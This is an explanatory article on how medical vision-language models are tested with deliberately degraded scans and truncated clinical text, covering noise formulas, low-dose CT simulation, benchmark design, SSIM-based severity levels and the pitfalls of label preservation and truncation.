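# Testing medical AI with noisy images and truncated text: how the tests work, what they measure and what they say about clinical use

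## What does an input perturbation test do?

In an input perturbation test, researchers deliberately change an AI system's input by a known amount and measure how its output changes. In medicine, the input is usually an image, such as a scan, with some accompanying text. Researchers may add noise to the image, blur it or cover part of it. They may also cut the text short, or remove either the image or the text entirely. Each change is called a perturbation, and the unaltered image or text used for comparison is called the clean input.

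Much recent testing involves vision-language models, which take an image and text together and answer in text or with a label. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model processes those numbers along with the words. Some of these models, such as GPT-5, are general products, while others, such as MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, are specialised for medicine. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found GPT-5 clearly better than the older GPT-4o at questions that combine images and text, though not quite ready for independent clinical use. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on visual question answering (VQA), where the model answers a written question about an image, on captioning, and on grounding, where it marks the location of something with a box.

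### A running case

In an invented case, a chest radiograph shows a pleural effusion on the left, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. It appears as a pale area that hides the lower edge of the lung. The referral note has two sentences: "A 71-year-old woman with heart failure has been breathless for three days. Breath sounds are faint at the left base." The question is "Is there a pleural effusion on the left?" The correct answer, or label, is Yes.

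The heart failure and faint breath sounds at the left base described in the note would make a doctor suspect fluid before seeing any image. A model could answer Yes on the same grounds, or simply because the question names a finding. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, without referral notes. One system, MedGemma-27B-text, received no image but still scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it answered Yes to almost everything. It scored 46.4% on 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers.

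### The procedure

The test uses cases with recorded correct answers. The testers run the model on the clean version of each case and count the correct answers. Then they apply one perturbation at a stated severity level, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and run the same model on the altered version. They keep everything else fixed, including the wording of the question and the rule for what counts as a Yes. They repeat this for each kind of perturbation at each severity level. *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues, 2021) defines the alteration as a function that takes a clean image x, a corruption type c and a severity s, and returns an altered image x̃. Anyone repeating the test needs to know both c and s.

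Each altered case thus has a clean version with the same patient and the same label. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, treat this one-to-one match as a feature that separates corruption tests from other tests on unfamiliar data. A difference between the two runs comes from the perturbation, unless the model also varies on identical input, as some do. DeepSeek-R1-7B, another text-only system in the chest radiograph study, changed 0.7% of its answers when Lotfinia and colleagues ran it again on the same input. A careful tester therefore repeats the clean run to measure this variation.

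The comparison can reveal differences between models that accuracy on clean inputs does not. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) tested image-only classifiers on 12 medical datasets. On clean images, the older network AlexNet and the newer ViT-B/16 had nearly the same balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), at 78.7% and 78.9%. On corrupted images, AlexNet fell to 62.9% and ViT-B/16 to 72.0%. Testers can also compare individual cases using the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes between the clean and the perturbed input. The flip rate can be high even when accuracy stays the same, if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

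### Label preservation

The test scores the model's answer to the altered case against the label of the clean case. This is fair only under the assumption of label preservation, which means that the original answer is still correct and can still be worked out from the altered input.

With light noise, the radiograph in the running case looks grainy, but the pale area at the left base is still easy to see. The correct answer is still Yes, and a model that switches to No has made an error. If the testers add so much noise that the lower edge of the lung disappears, nobody could detect the effusion from the image. The patient still has it, however, so Yes remains the correct answer in the answer key. A model that replies that the image is too noisy to judge therefore loses the point, even though a model that says Yes to everything would get it.

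The same can happen with text. Truncation cuts text off at a set point and discards everything after (or before) it. The referral note has twenty words and the question eight. If the software joins the two and keeps the first twenty words, the model receives the whole note but no question, so a Yes from the model doesn't answer the question. If the testers instead keep the first twelve words of the note and leave the question in place, the model loses the remark about breath sounds but can still answer from the radiograph. Both cuts remove eight words, so the number of words removed is a poor guide to the damage.

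Some perturbations make the label wrong. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) mentions horizontal flipping among the changes used in earlier stress tests. Flipping may be harmless in a photo of a mole, but in the running case it makes the effusion appear on the patient's right, while the question is still about the left.

Scores alone are a poor guide to how much damage a radiograph tolerates. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), a study of models that match radiographs with reports, notes that blur removes fine structure that a reader needs. At certain blur levels, some of the models it compared kept more of their performance on clean images than others did, which the study attributes to unstable rankings, not robustness. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) suggests either limiting the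 size of the change or having people relabel the altered images. Its labelling screen includes an option to say that it is unclear what the image shows. Radiologists would have to do the relabelling for radiographs, which makes it expensive. Navarro and colleagues instead limited severity to keep their networks' performance above 0.49 on a validation set. This stops scores from collapsing, but the limit depends on what a network can do and does not show what a radiologist could still see.

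The labels are also less reliable than a true answer key. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining brain tumours, argues that expert labels are better understood as approximations. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists who read the same 200 unaltered radiographs agreed on 81% of them. When experts disagree on a case, a change in the model's answer is weak evidence that the noise did harm.

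### Three aims that call for different answers

Testers may want to know whether a model's answers stay stable when they should, whether it uses the evidence it receives, or whether it detects input too poor to answer from. The model's correct response to an altered input depends on which of these they are testing, as the running case shows.

| Change to the running case | Right response | What the test examines |
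| --- | --- | --- |
| Light noise on the radiograph | Yes, as before | Stability |
| A radiograph from a patient without an effusion; note removed, question unchanged | No | Use of the evidence |
| Pure noise in place of the radiograph; note removed | A statement that the image is insufficient | Recognition of insufficient input |

Stability is the easiest property to achieve by accident. In tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question, whatever the image. No amount of noise would change such a model's answers, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only stability.

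Testers can find out whether a model uses the image only by making a change that ought to alter the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each radiograph with one from another patient who had the opposite label for the finding in question. Four systems responded to the change in label, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their previously correct answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0%, and it changed 13.6% when the new radiograph had the same label, so its changes had little to do with the finding.

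The same study also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. For pleural effusion, this changed 25.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers and 5.9% of Gemma-4-26B's. Two radiologists who read masked images across eight findings changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers, so Gemma-4-26B's low rate does not establish that it hardly uses the fluid in the image. Signs of disease often remain outside the blacked-out box, so masking may remove less evidence than intended. Swapping the radiograph is the cleaner test because the new one has a different label.

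Evidence removal tests whether a model recognises insufficient input by taking away the part it needs to answer. The right response is then abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the input is insufficient. In the chest radiograph study, Gemma-4-26B abstained on 840 of 1,852 questions when it received an image of pure noise, and on 1,599 when it received a photograph of a cat. Whenever it answered a question about a finding in these two conditions, it answered No, and so did the other two vision-language models that otherwise used the image. For the woman in the running case, that answer would be a false all-clear given without a radiograph.

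Tests on other kinds of image give similar results. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the loss of a valid image did not lead most of the models it tested to abstain. The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model abstained in 12% of cases when asked directly and in 72% when the prompt told it to describe the image first.

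A score designed for one aim can mislead when used for another. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without them. GPT-4o scored far below random guessing because it often refused to answer, and each refusal counted as an error. Several models with higher scores had guessed. GPT-4o was better than these models at noticing that the image was missing, even though its accuracy was lower. Testers therefore need to decide before the run which response counts as right at each severity level, including the level at which the right response changes from "Yes" to abstaining.

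### From ImageNet-C to medical images

The current procedure comes from work on everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types fell into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, gave researchers a fixed set of 75 corruptions, so they could no longer pick the ones their own model handled best. Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train on these corruptions.

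"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines two quantities that later work often confuses. Corruption robustness is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y), the probability that the model f gives the correct label y for an image x after corruption c. Perturbation robustness is the average of P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)), the probability that a slight change ε leaves the model's answer unchanged. The second formula doesn't include the correct label, so a model that always answers Yes can score perfectly on it. The paper's main finding was that between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, the error on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the extra error that corruption caused, relative to AlexNet's, hardly improved.

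Some perturbation tests damage the input without taking the model into account, for example by adding random noise. An adversarial attack instead searches for a small change that makes a particular model fail. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) uses both methods on chest X-ray models. It adds random noise to every pixel, and separately runs an attack that repeatedly tries small changes to find those that push the model's internal representation furthest from the original. The random noise is used to estimate average behaviour, and the attack to estimate the worst case.

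Medical imaging was slower to adopt the approach, according to *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*. By 2021, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* had built a medical benchmark with five severity levels, and Navarro and colleagues had tested seven corruptions on X-ray and CT images. Snow and frost make little sense on a CT scan, so Di Salvo and colleagues chose corruptions to suit each of nine kinds of medical image, such as several types of noise for chest X-rays and the dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves on pictures of skin. In 2026, Cui and colleagues extended the method to models that handle images and text together, using 40 perturbation types. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) still described robustness as less systematically studied for vision-language models in general than for image classifiers.

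### Artificial damage and a change of hospital

People run these tests because they worry about distribution shift, which is any systematic difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from one hospital's images and then does badly on images from another hospital with different equipment. Differences in how images are made (the scanner, its settings, the processing afterwards) are called acquisition shift. Patients and reporting habits can also differ.

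Added noise imitates at most a little of the variation between hospitals' data. The direct check is external validation, which means testing the model on real data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Unlike a perturbation test, external validation has no clean version of each case for comparison, so a drop in score may come from the scanner, the patients or the way the second hospital labelled its images. Researchers therefore report the two results separately. For example, Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026) report in *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models* that their model's accuracy on one set of radiology questions was 78.9% in a cross-domain test and 75.6% under perturbation.

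Islam and colleagues ran both kinds of test on chest X-ray classifiers. They trained the classifiers on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and validated them externally on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the finding above a random case without it. Before any perturbation, one of the classifiers, a DenseNet, had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88 across patient groups at recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding in CheXpert, and 0.81 to 0.84 in MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, its AUC was slightly higher in MIMIC-CXR, at 0.88 to 0.90, than in CheXpert, at 0.86 to 0.88.

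## How is a medical image degraded on purpose, and how is the strength set?

A computer stores a greyscale radiograph as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. In an 8-bit image, the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white. Most perturbations are short calculations on this grid, and each has a setting that controls its strength. In the formulas below, x is the original value of a pixel and x̃ is its new value.

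### The standard operations

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number n to every pixel:

x̃ = x + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Researchers often give σ, the standard deviation of the noise, as a fraction of the brightness range. In an 8-bit image, a σ of 0.1 means 0.1 × 255 = 25.5 grey levels, so about two thirds of the pixels that started at 128 end up between 102 and 154. Software then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. This clipping removes all the negative noise in the black background around the body, which raises the average brightness there by about 10 grey levels.

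Other researchers give σ directly in grey levels, which makes strengths easy to misread. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, tested a model for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, using noise with a σ of 1 to 6 grey levels. The largest σ was about 0.024 of the range, less than a quarter of the σ in the example above.

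Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, overwrites some pixels and leaves the rest alone:

x̃ = 0 with probability p/2, 255 with probability p/2, and x otherwise

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In Gaussian blur, the weight of a neighbour at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ is now a width in pixels. Motion blur averages along a line. For a horizontal movement of L pixels, the new value in row i and column j is:

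x̃(i, j) = [x(i, j) + x(i, j−1) + … + x(i, j−L+1)] / L

Suppose a vertical fracture line is one pixel wide and 50 grey levels darker than the surrounding bone. After a horizontal motion blur with L = 5, the line becomes a band five pixels wide and 10 levels darker than the bone. The pleural effusion in the running case is far wider than five pixels, so the same blur softens its edge and changes little else.

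Testers change brightness by adding a constant (x̃ = x + b) or multiplying by one (x̃ = a × x). They change contrast by moving every pixel towards or away from the image's mean value m:

x̃ = m + c × (x − m)

A value of c below 1 lowers the contrast. These changes lose little information until pixel values are clipped at 0 or 255. For example, adding 60 to every pixel turns all values of 195 and above into 255, so any detail within that bright area disappears. Gamma correction, a related operation, changes brightness nonlinearly by setting x̃ = 255 × (x/255)^γ.

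Pixelation divides the image into blocks of k × k pixels and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value.

JPEG compression also works in blocks, of 8 × 8 pixels. The software rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It divides the amount F of each pattern by a step size q, rounds to a whole number, and multiplies by q again when someone opens the file:

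F̃ = q × round(F/q)

With F = 14, the pattern comes back as 10 when q = 10 and as 0 when q = 40. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so more of the fine patterns are lost.

### The order of the steps

Many image encoders accept only one image size, so software shrinks a large radiograph before the model processes it. Testers might add noise with a σ of 25.5 grey levels to a radiograph of 896 × 896 pixels, which the software then reduces to 224 × 224 by averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels. The average of 16 independent random numbers has a standard deviation of σ/√16, so the noise falls to a quarter, or about 6.4 grey levels. If the testers shrink the radiograph before adding the noise, the model gets the full 25.5. A paper would describe both tests as "Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1". The noise also stays at 25.5 if the software shrinks the noisy radiograph by keeping every fourth pixel, without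 averaging.

*RoMIA* (Anand, Krithivasan and Roy, 2024) compared clean chest radiographs with digitally altered versions and smartphone photographs of them. The differences were mostly in the high frequencies, which carry the finest detail, so shrinking an image removes much of the damage along with much of that detail.

The order matters for blur in the same way. A Gaussian blur with a σ of 2 pixels, followed by a fourfold reduction, is roughly equivalent to a blur with a σ of 0.5 pixels on the small image. Lin and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. When they blurred small crops of 240 × 240 pixels, their model's accuracy fell from 92.0% on clean images to 90.3% with a σ of 0.5 and 76.3% with a σ of 2.

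CT adds a further step because scanners record density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0, and software then maps a chosen window of that scale to the grey levels. Noise of 40 HU equals 25.5 grey levels in a window 400 HU wide, but about 7 in a window 1,500 HU wide. A CT test is therefore hard to repeat unless the testers state the window as well as the order of noise, resizing and compression.

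### How noise arises in a scanner

X-ray noise comes mainly from random variation in the number of photons detected. If a detector element receives N photons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √N, so the relative noise is √N/N = 1/√N. With 10,000 photons, that is 1%. Halving the dose reduces the count to 5,000 photons and raises the relative noise by a factor of √2, to 1.41%.

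Real scans follow this rule approximately. In *Validation of a Low Dose Simulation Technique for Computed Tomography Images*, Muenzel, Koehler and colleagues (2014) scanned an anaesthetised pig at several X-ray tube settings, measured in milliampere-seconds (mAs), which are proportional to dose. The noise was 21.0 HU at 80 mAs, 29.0 at 40, 42.9 at 20 and 68.4 at 10. The three successive halvings of the mAs multiplied the noise by 1.38, 1.48 and 1.59.

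Electronic noise in the detector could explain why the factor grew, since it does not shrink with the dose. Kiss, Biguri and colleagues (2025) note in *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* that electronic noise is usually negligible until few photons reach the detector. Image noise also varied across the body. At 10 mAs, Muenzel and colleagues measured 66.3 HU in the abdominal wall and 206.3 HU in the pelvis, where thick bone stops more of the photons. Adding noise with one σ for the whole image does not reproduce this variation.

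CT noise also has a texture. A CT scanner measures how much of the X-ray beam gets through the body along many lines, and software reconstructs the image from these measurements. An error in one measurement affects pixels all along its line, so neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. This produces blotches and streaks, whereas artificial noise added to each pixel independently looks like fine grain. Shrinking an image by averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, but it reduces real CT noise less because neighbouring errors are correlated.

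MRI scanners record a signal in two channels, each with its own Gaussian noise, and most MR images show the combined magnitude:

M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²)

Here A is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the noise in the two channels. The resulting noise has a Rician distribution, which is close to Gaussian where A is large. Where A is zero, as in air, M cannot fall below zero, so the noise averages about 1.25σ and turns black areas grey.

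Speckle in ultrasound arises when echoes from many tiny structures reinforce or cancel one another. Testers usually imitate it by multiplying each pixel value x by a random factor, x̃ = x × (1 + n), where n is the noise. This gives bright tissue more noise than dark fluid. But if they draw n separately for each pixel, they don't reproduce the grain of real speckle, which extends over several pixels.

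### Simulating a low-dose CT scan

To get the texture right, researchers can add the noise before the reconstruction. *Assessing Robustness to Noise* (2020), a study of AI triage of head CT, does this on the grounds that earlier work had found it more accurate than adding noise to the finished image. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the raw measurements, called projections, of a normal-dose scan. Manufacturers often keep these to themselves, in which case software can calculate approximate projections from the finished image.
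2. Convert each projection value p into a photon count, N = N₀ × exp(−p), where N₀ is the number of photons the tube sends along that line.
3. Multiply the count by the dose fraction d, such as 0.1 for a tenth of the dose.
4. Add random noise for the photons and for the electronics.
5. Convert the counts back into projection values and reconstruct the image.

The fourth step must account for the noise already in the normal-dose scan. A photon count with mean N has variance N. Multiplying the count by the dose fraction d reduces the variance to d²N, but a real scan at that dose would have a variance of dN. The software should therefore add noise with a variance equal to the difference, d(1 − d)N. At a tenth of the dose, the scaled scan has a variance of 0.01N and a real scan would have 0.1N, so the added noise should have a variance of 0.09N.

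*A low dose simulation tool for CT systems with energy integrating detectors* derives a correction for the noise already in the scan and adds recorded detector noise instead of artificial noise. Muenzel and colleagues tested this algorithm on a pig. They simulated lower doses from a 100 mAs scan and compared the results with real scans at those doses. At 20 mAs the simulated noise was 42.5 HU and the real noise 42.9 HU; at 10 mAs the figures were 68.7 and 68.4 HU. Four radiologists then judged whether images were real or simulated and were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. These results strongly support the method, but they come from one animal, one scanner and one smooth reconstruction filter.

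Researchers now simulate low-dose CT with both elaborate and simple methods. *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT* used lung-screening scans simulated at about 10% of the full dose. The simulation accounted for the scanner's beam filter, automatic exposure control and electronic noise. One method in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics* (2026) calculates projections from the finished image, then adds Poisson noise to model the photons and Gaussian noise to model the electronics.

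Kiss and colleagues scanned the same objects at high and low dose, then trained some networks to remove the real low-dose noise and others to remove a simulated version. Their simple simulation assumed that all photons had the same energy and that no scattered photons reached the detector. The networks trained on real noise were better at cleaning real noisy scans, judged by the reconstructed images. Although these were denoising networks, the result is a reason to doubt that a diagnostic model would respond to simulated and real noise in the same way.

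Another method works on finished images and still keeps the texture of the noise. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) subtracts a full-dose chest CT from a version of it at 10% of the dose, which leaves only noise. Adding a scaled copy of this noise image to the full-dose image simulates other doses. Since noise variance is inversely proportional to dose, the noise image has 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 times the variance of the full-dose noise. Simulating half the dose requires adding only 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 times that variance, so the noise image is multiplied by √(1/9), or a third. The method probably underestimates electronic noise at very low doses.

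The shortcut of inserting noise into finished images is harder with newer scanners. Moriakov and colleagues (2024) describe it as intractable when the scanner uses iterative or deep-learning reconstruction. These methods are non-linear, so noise at one dose is not simply a scaled copy of noise at another.

Even realistic noise can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits what is visible. *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes* shows a scan of a 61-year-old man at full dose and at a simulated 10% of that dose. Two of his smaller lymph nodes are not clearly visible in the low-dose version.

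### How three benchmarks choose their perturbations

Benchmark designers have to decide whether to give every kind of image the same perturbations. Di Salvo and colleagues tailored those in MedMNIST-C to each kind of image. All 12 datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation. Microscope slides also get stain deposits and air bubbles but no added noise, while breast ultrasound gets speckle but no Gaussian noise. The number of perturbation types ranges from 6 for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the layers of the retina, to 15 for photographs of skin, counting an increase and a decrease in brightness as two types.

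The choice of degradations is only partly based on the physics of imaging. The abdominal CT datasets get the same four kinds of noise as the chest X-rays, and because this noise is added to finished images, it lacks the texture of real CT noise. None of the 12 datasets contains MRI.

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, took the opposite approach with MediMeta-C. They applied the same seven perturbations to five datasets: blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and OCT scans. The perturbations are Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. Each has five severity levels, which makes 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 test sets. They also describe JPEG compression as part of the benchmark but report no results for it.

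Imam and colleagues criticise MedMNIST-C for its low resolution and for having perturbations chosen by image type. They also argue that it does not account for medical images having less fine detail than everyday photographs.

The point about resolution has some merit, because Di Salvo and colleagues used images of 224 × 224 pixels, and a hairline fracture or a tiny calcification may be invisible at that size even before any perturbation. But the vision-language models that Imam and colleagues compared also work on images of about 224 × 224 pixels, so any extra pixels in the source image are lost before they reach the model, possibly along with some of the damage. Imam and colleagues do not give the pixel dimensions of their images, so it is hard to tell how much their benchmark gains from higher resolution.

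MedMNIST-C chooses perturbations by type of image, which seems to be a strength. Zoom blur, for example, imitates a camera whose focus or distance changes during the exposure, and it is not clear what would cause it in a mammogram. But this makes average scores hard to compare across datasets, because one average covers 6 perturbations and another 15. MediMeta-C avoids this problem. *Histopath-C*, a newer benchmark for microscope slides of tissue, also uses faults specific to its images, such as staining and contamination.

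MedFM-Robust combines both approaches. Cui and colleagues apply 12 general perturbations to all images:

- Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise
- Gaussian blur and motion blur
- changes in brightness and contrast
- JPEG compression and pixelation
- rotation, scaling and translation

Another 28 perturbations are specific to particular kinds of image, and each dataset gets only the relevant ones. CT scans get streaks like those from metal implants, and MR images get ghosting and uneven brightness. Ultrasound images get acoustic shadows and repeated echoes, while X-rays get scatter, exposure changes and grid patterns. Of the 15 perturbations that most harmed the performance of models that outline structures, nine were among these 28, which supports the approach of MedMNIST-C.

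All three benchmarks leave out some plausible faults, such as the glare, interference stripes and tilt that appear when someone photographs a radiograph on a screen. Anand and colleagues simulated these faults.

### Fixed settings and similarity scores

The simplest way to define severity is to fix the setting for each level. In MedMNIST-C, for example, the factor for increasing brightness might go from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. Di Salvo and colleagues chose such values separately for each dataset. Fixed settings are easy to repeat, but level 3 noise and level 3 blur may not do comparable damage, because their designers chose the two scales independently.

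Some fixed settings also have a physical meaning. The lymph node study simulated scans at 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the full dose. A hospital that plans to lower its dose can look up the relevant level, which it can't do with a σ of 0.1.

Cui and colleagues instead tried to make the levels comparable across perturbations by using the structural similarity index measure (SSIM). SSIM compares small matching patches of the clean and altered images in brightness, contrast and pattern:

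SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the mean brightness of the two patches, σₓ² and σᵧ² their variances, and σₓᵧ their covariance, which is high when both patches have the same pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. Software averages the result over patches across the whole image, and identical images score 1.

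MedFM-Robust assigns an SSIM of 0.90–0.98 to level 1, 0.80–0.89 to level 2, 0.70–0.79 to level 3, 0.60–0.69 to level 4 and 0.50–0.59 to level 5. The software finds the setting for each level by binary search. It tries the middle of a range of settings and measures the SSIM. If the image is still too similar to the original, it searches the stronger half of the range next. If the image has changed too much, it searches the weaker half. It repeats this until the SSIM falls within the level's band or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Some perturbations never reach level 5, however strong the setting, and Cui and colleagues do not say which.

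### Why equal similarity can mean unequal harm

SSIM responds very differently to noise and blur in flat areas. Noise with standard deviation σ reduces the SSIM of a flat patch to about C₂/(σ² + C₂), where C₂ is usually 58.5 for 8-bit images. A σ of 25.5 grey levels therefore gives an SSIM of about 0.08. Blur does not change a flat patch, so the SSIM stays at 1. For images with a large empty background, the binary search will give weak noise and strong blur the same severity level.

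SSIM also gives every part of the image equal weight, whether or not it matters for the diagnosis. If a CT image of 512 × 512 pixels shows a nodule 10 pixels across, and SSIM uses patches of 11 × 11 pixels, only about 400 of some 262,000 patches touch the nodule. Blurring away the nodule alone would leave the average SSIM above 0.998, even if the SSIM of all these patches fell to zero. By the bands of MedFM-Robust, this image would be too similar to the original even for level 1, although the nodule is gone. Perturbing the whole image is less extreme but has the same problem. The same blur may erase a small nodule and leave a large effusion easy to see, and SSIM does not measure this difference.

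The scaphoid study allows a test with real radiographs because Lin and colleagues measured both the SSIM and their model's accuracy on 640 images after each change. The table adds the MedFM-Robust level that matches each SSIM.

| Change | Mean SSIM | Matching level | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.000 | – | 92.0% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 pixels | 0.918 | 1 | 76.3% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 pixels | 0.867 | 2 | 72.0% |
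| Greyscale noise, σ = 5 grey levels | 0.844 | 2 | 81.7% |
| Whole radiograph resized to 1,400 pixels wide | 0.875 | 2 | 89.4% |
| Whole radiograph resized to 800 pixels wide | 0.765 | 3 | 85.2% |

At level 2, accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 89.4%. A level 1 blur lowered accuracy more than a level 3 resizing. The SSIM after resizing may be low partly because the image shifted slightly when the software cropped the scaphoid from the resized radiograph. Such shifts would not hide a fracture.

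Accuracy can fall without a loss of diagnostic information, though. With a blur of 2 pixels, the model still found 90.9% of the fractures, compared with 91.2% on clean images. Its accuracy fell because it also reported fractures in many healthy bones. These figures show that degradations with equal SSIM can harm this model to different degrees. Radiologists would have to examine the blurred images to determine whether the fractures were still visible.

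Lin and colleagues also report a result in favour of SSIM. They pooled 18,560 altered images, leaving out those with artificially enhanced local contrast, and sorted them into 25 groups by SSIM. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the group's average SSIM. But pooling mixes types of damage within each group, which can hide differences between the types. SSIM may therefore be a fair guide to the average harm from a mixture of damage types, even if blur and noise with the same SSIM reduce accuracy by different amounts.

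Lin and colleagues reject SSIM for geometric changes because it compares pixels at the same position in both images. Rotating a radiograph by a few degrees moves almost every edge and lowers the SSIM, although a radiologist could read the image just as easily. MedFM-Robust nevertheless uses SSIM to set the strength of its rotations, scalings and translations.

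## What is tested when clinical text is cut short?

A medical AI system may receive several kinds of text, and the effect of losing some of it depends on the kind. A model that answers questions about a scan always needs the question. It may also receive the patient's history, a referral note, or the report of an earlier scan. Radiologists call the stated reason for a scan the indication. Some systems read a whole hospital record, which can exceed the maximum number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model accepts. The software must then drop the excess.

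### The question and the referral note

If testers keep only the first four words of the question in the running case, the model receives "Is there a pleural", which could be about fluid, thickening or a plaque. No doctor could answer that, even with a clear radiograph. If testers cut the referral note in half but keep the whole question, the model can still answer from the radiograph.

A paper could describe both halving the question and halving the note as "50% truncation". Suppose a tester halves the question in 50 cases and the note in another 50. With the full text, the model answers 45 cases correctly in each group, an accuracy of 90%. After the cuts, it still answers 45 correctly in the group with halved notes, but only 25 in the group with halved questions, which is about what guessing would give. Its overall accuracy falls to 70%. The two groups need separate scores because the combined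 figure suggests a moderate sensitivity to missing text, when halving the note did not change the model's accuracy and halving the question removed the task it was being tested on.

Software that puts the question after the note and then cuts from the end can accidentally remove the question from only the cases with long notes.

### Where to cut, and how much

The direction of the cut matters even in a very short text. The last four words of the question, "effusion on the left", are still enough to answer it. In the referral note, a cut from the end removes the mention of faint breath sounds, while a cut from the start removes the patient's age and the mention of heart failure. In a long chronological record, a cut from the end removes the latest notes, and a cut from the start removes the reason for admission.

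Structured reports make it easier to predict what a cut will remove. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives an example that lists findings for the lungs first, then the pleura (the membranes around the lungs), then the heart. If all reports follow this order, a cut from the end removes the heart findings first. A tester might then conclude that a model handles heart findings poorly, when the cut had removed them.

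Testers also choose whether to cut at a token or at the end of a sentence. Cutting at a token lets them shorten the text in small steps but can change the meaning. If a cut removes the first three words of "There is no evidence of pneumothorax", the model receives "evidence of pneumothorax", which suggests a collapsed lung that the patient does not have. Cutting whole sentences avoids this, but the steps are larger. The note in the running case, for example, has only two sentences, of 12 and 8 words.

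A test can remove a fixed share of the text or whatever exceeds a fixed length. Removing half takes 10 words from the 20-word note in the running case and 1,000 from a 2,000-word record. Keeping the first 100 words leaves the note intact and removes 95% of the record. Cutting at a fixed length is closer to what an input limit does, but how much information it removes depends on how people write.

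A dataset from NHS England, which runs England's health service, could be used to study the effect of cutting clinical text short. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes 70 invented patients with about 20 to 50 notes each, covering a hospital stay from admission until just before discharge. The software that generates the notes can give each invented member of staff a writing style, from flowing narrative to terse abbreviations. A limit of 100 words would probably remove more of what happened from a narrative note than from a terse one. Clinicians have not reviewed the released notes individually, so a tester would need to check that the facts in a record agree before cutting it.

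Cutting text by position is easy to automate, but it removes whatever is there. Testers can instead remove text by content, for example by deleting every examination finding. Someone with clinical knowledge has to label the passages first, but the result is much easier to interpret. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, an article summarising research on language models, reports that accuracy fell most when the models lost examination findings or test results. The history of the illness and past medical problems mattered less, and demographic details generally had smaller effects on simpler queries. By this ranking, the eight words about breath sounds in the running case should matter more than the patient's age.

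### Separating lost information from altered text

Shortening a note changes both its length and its content. A model might respond to the change in length or format even if no important information was removed. To separate the two effects, testers can delete an equal amount of irrelevant text from another copy of the same note.

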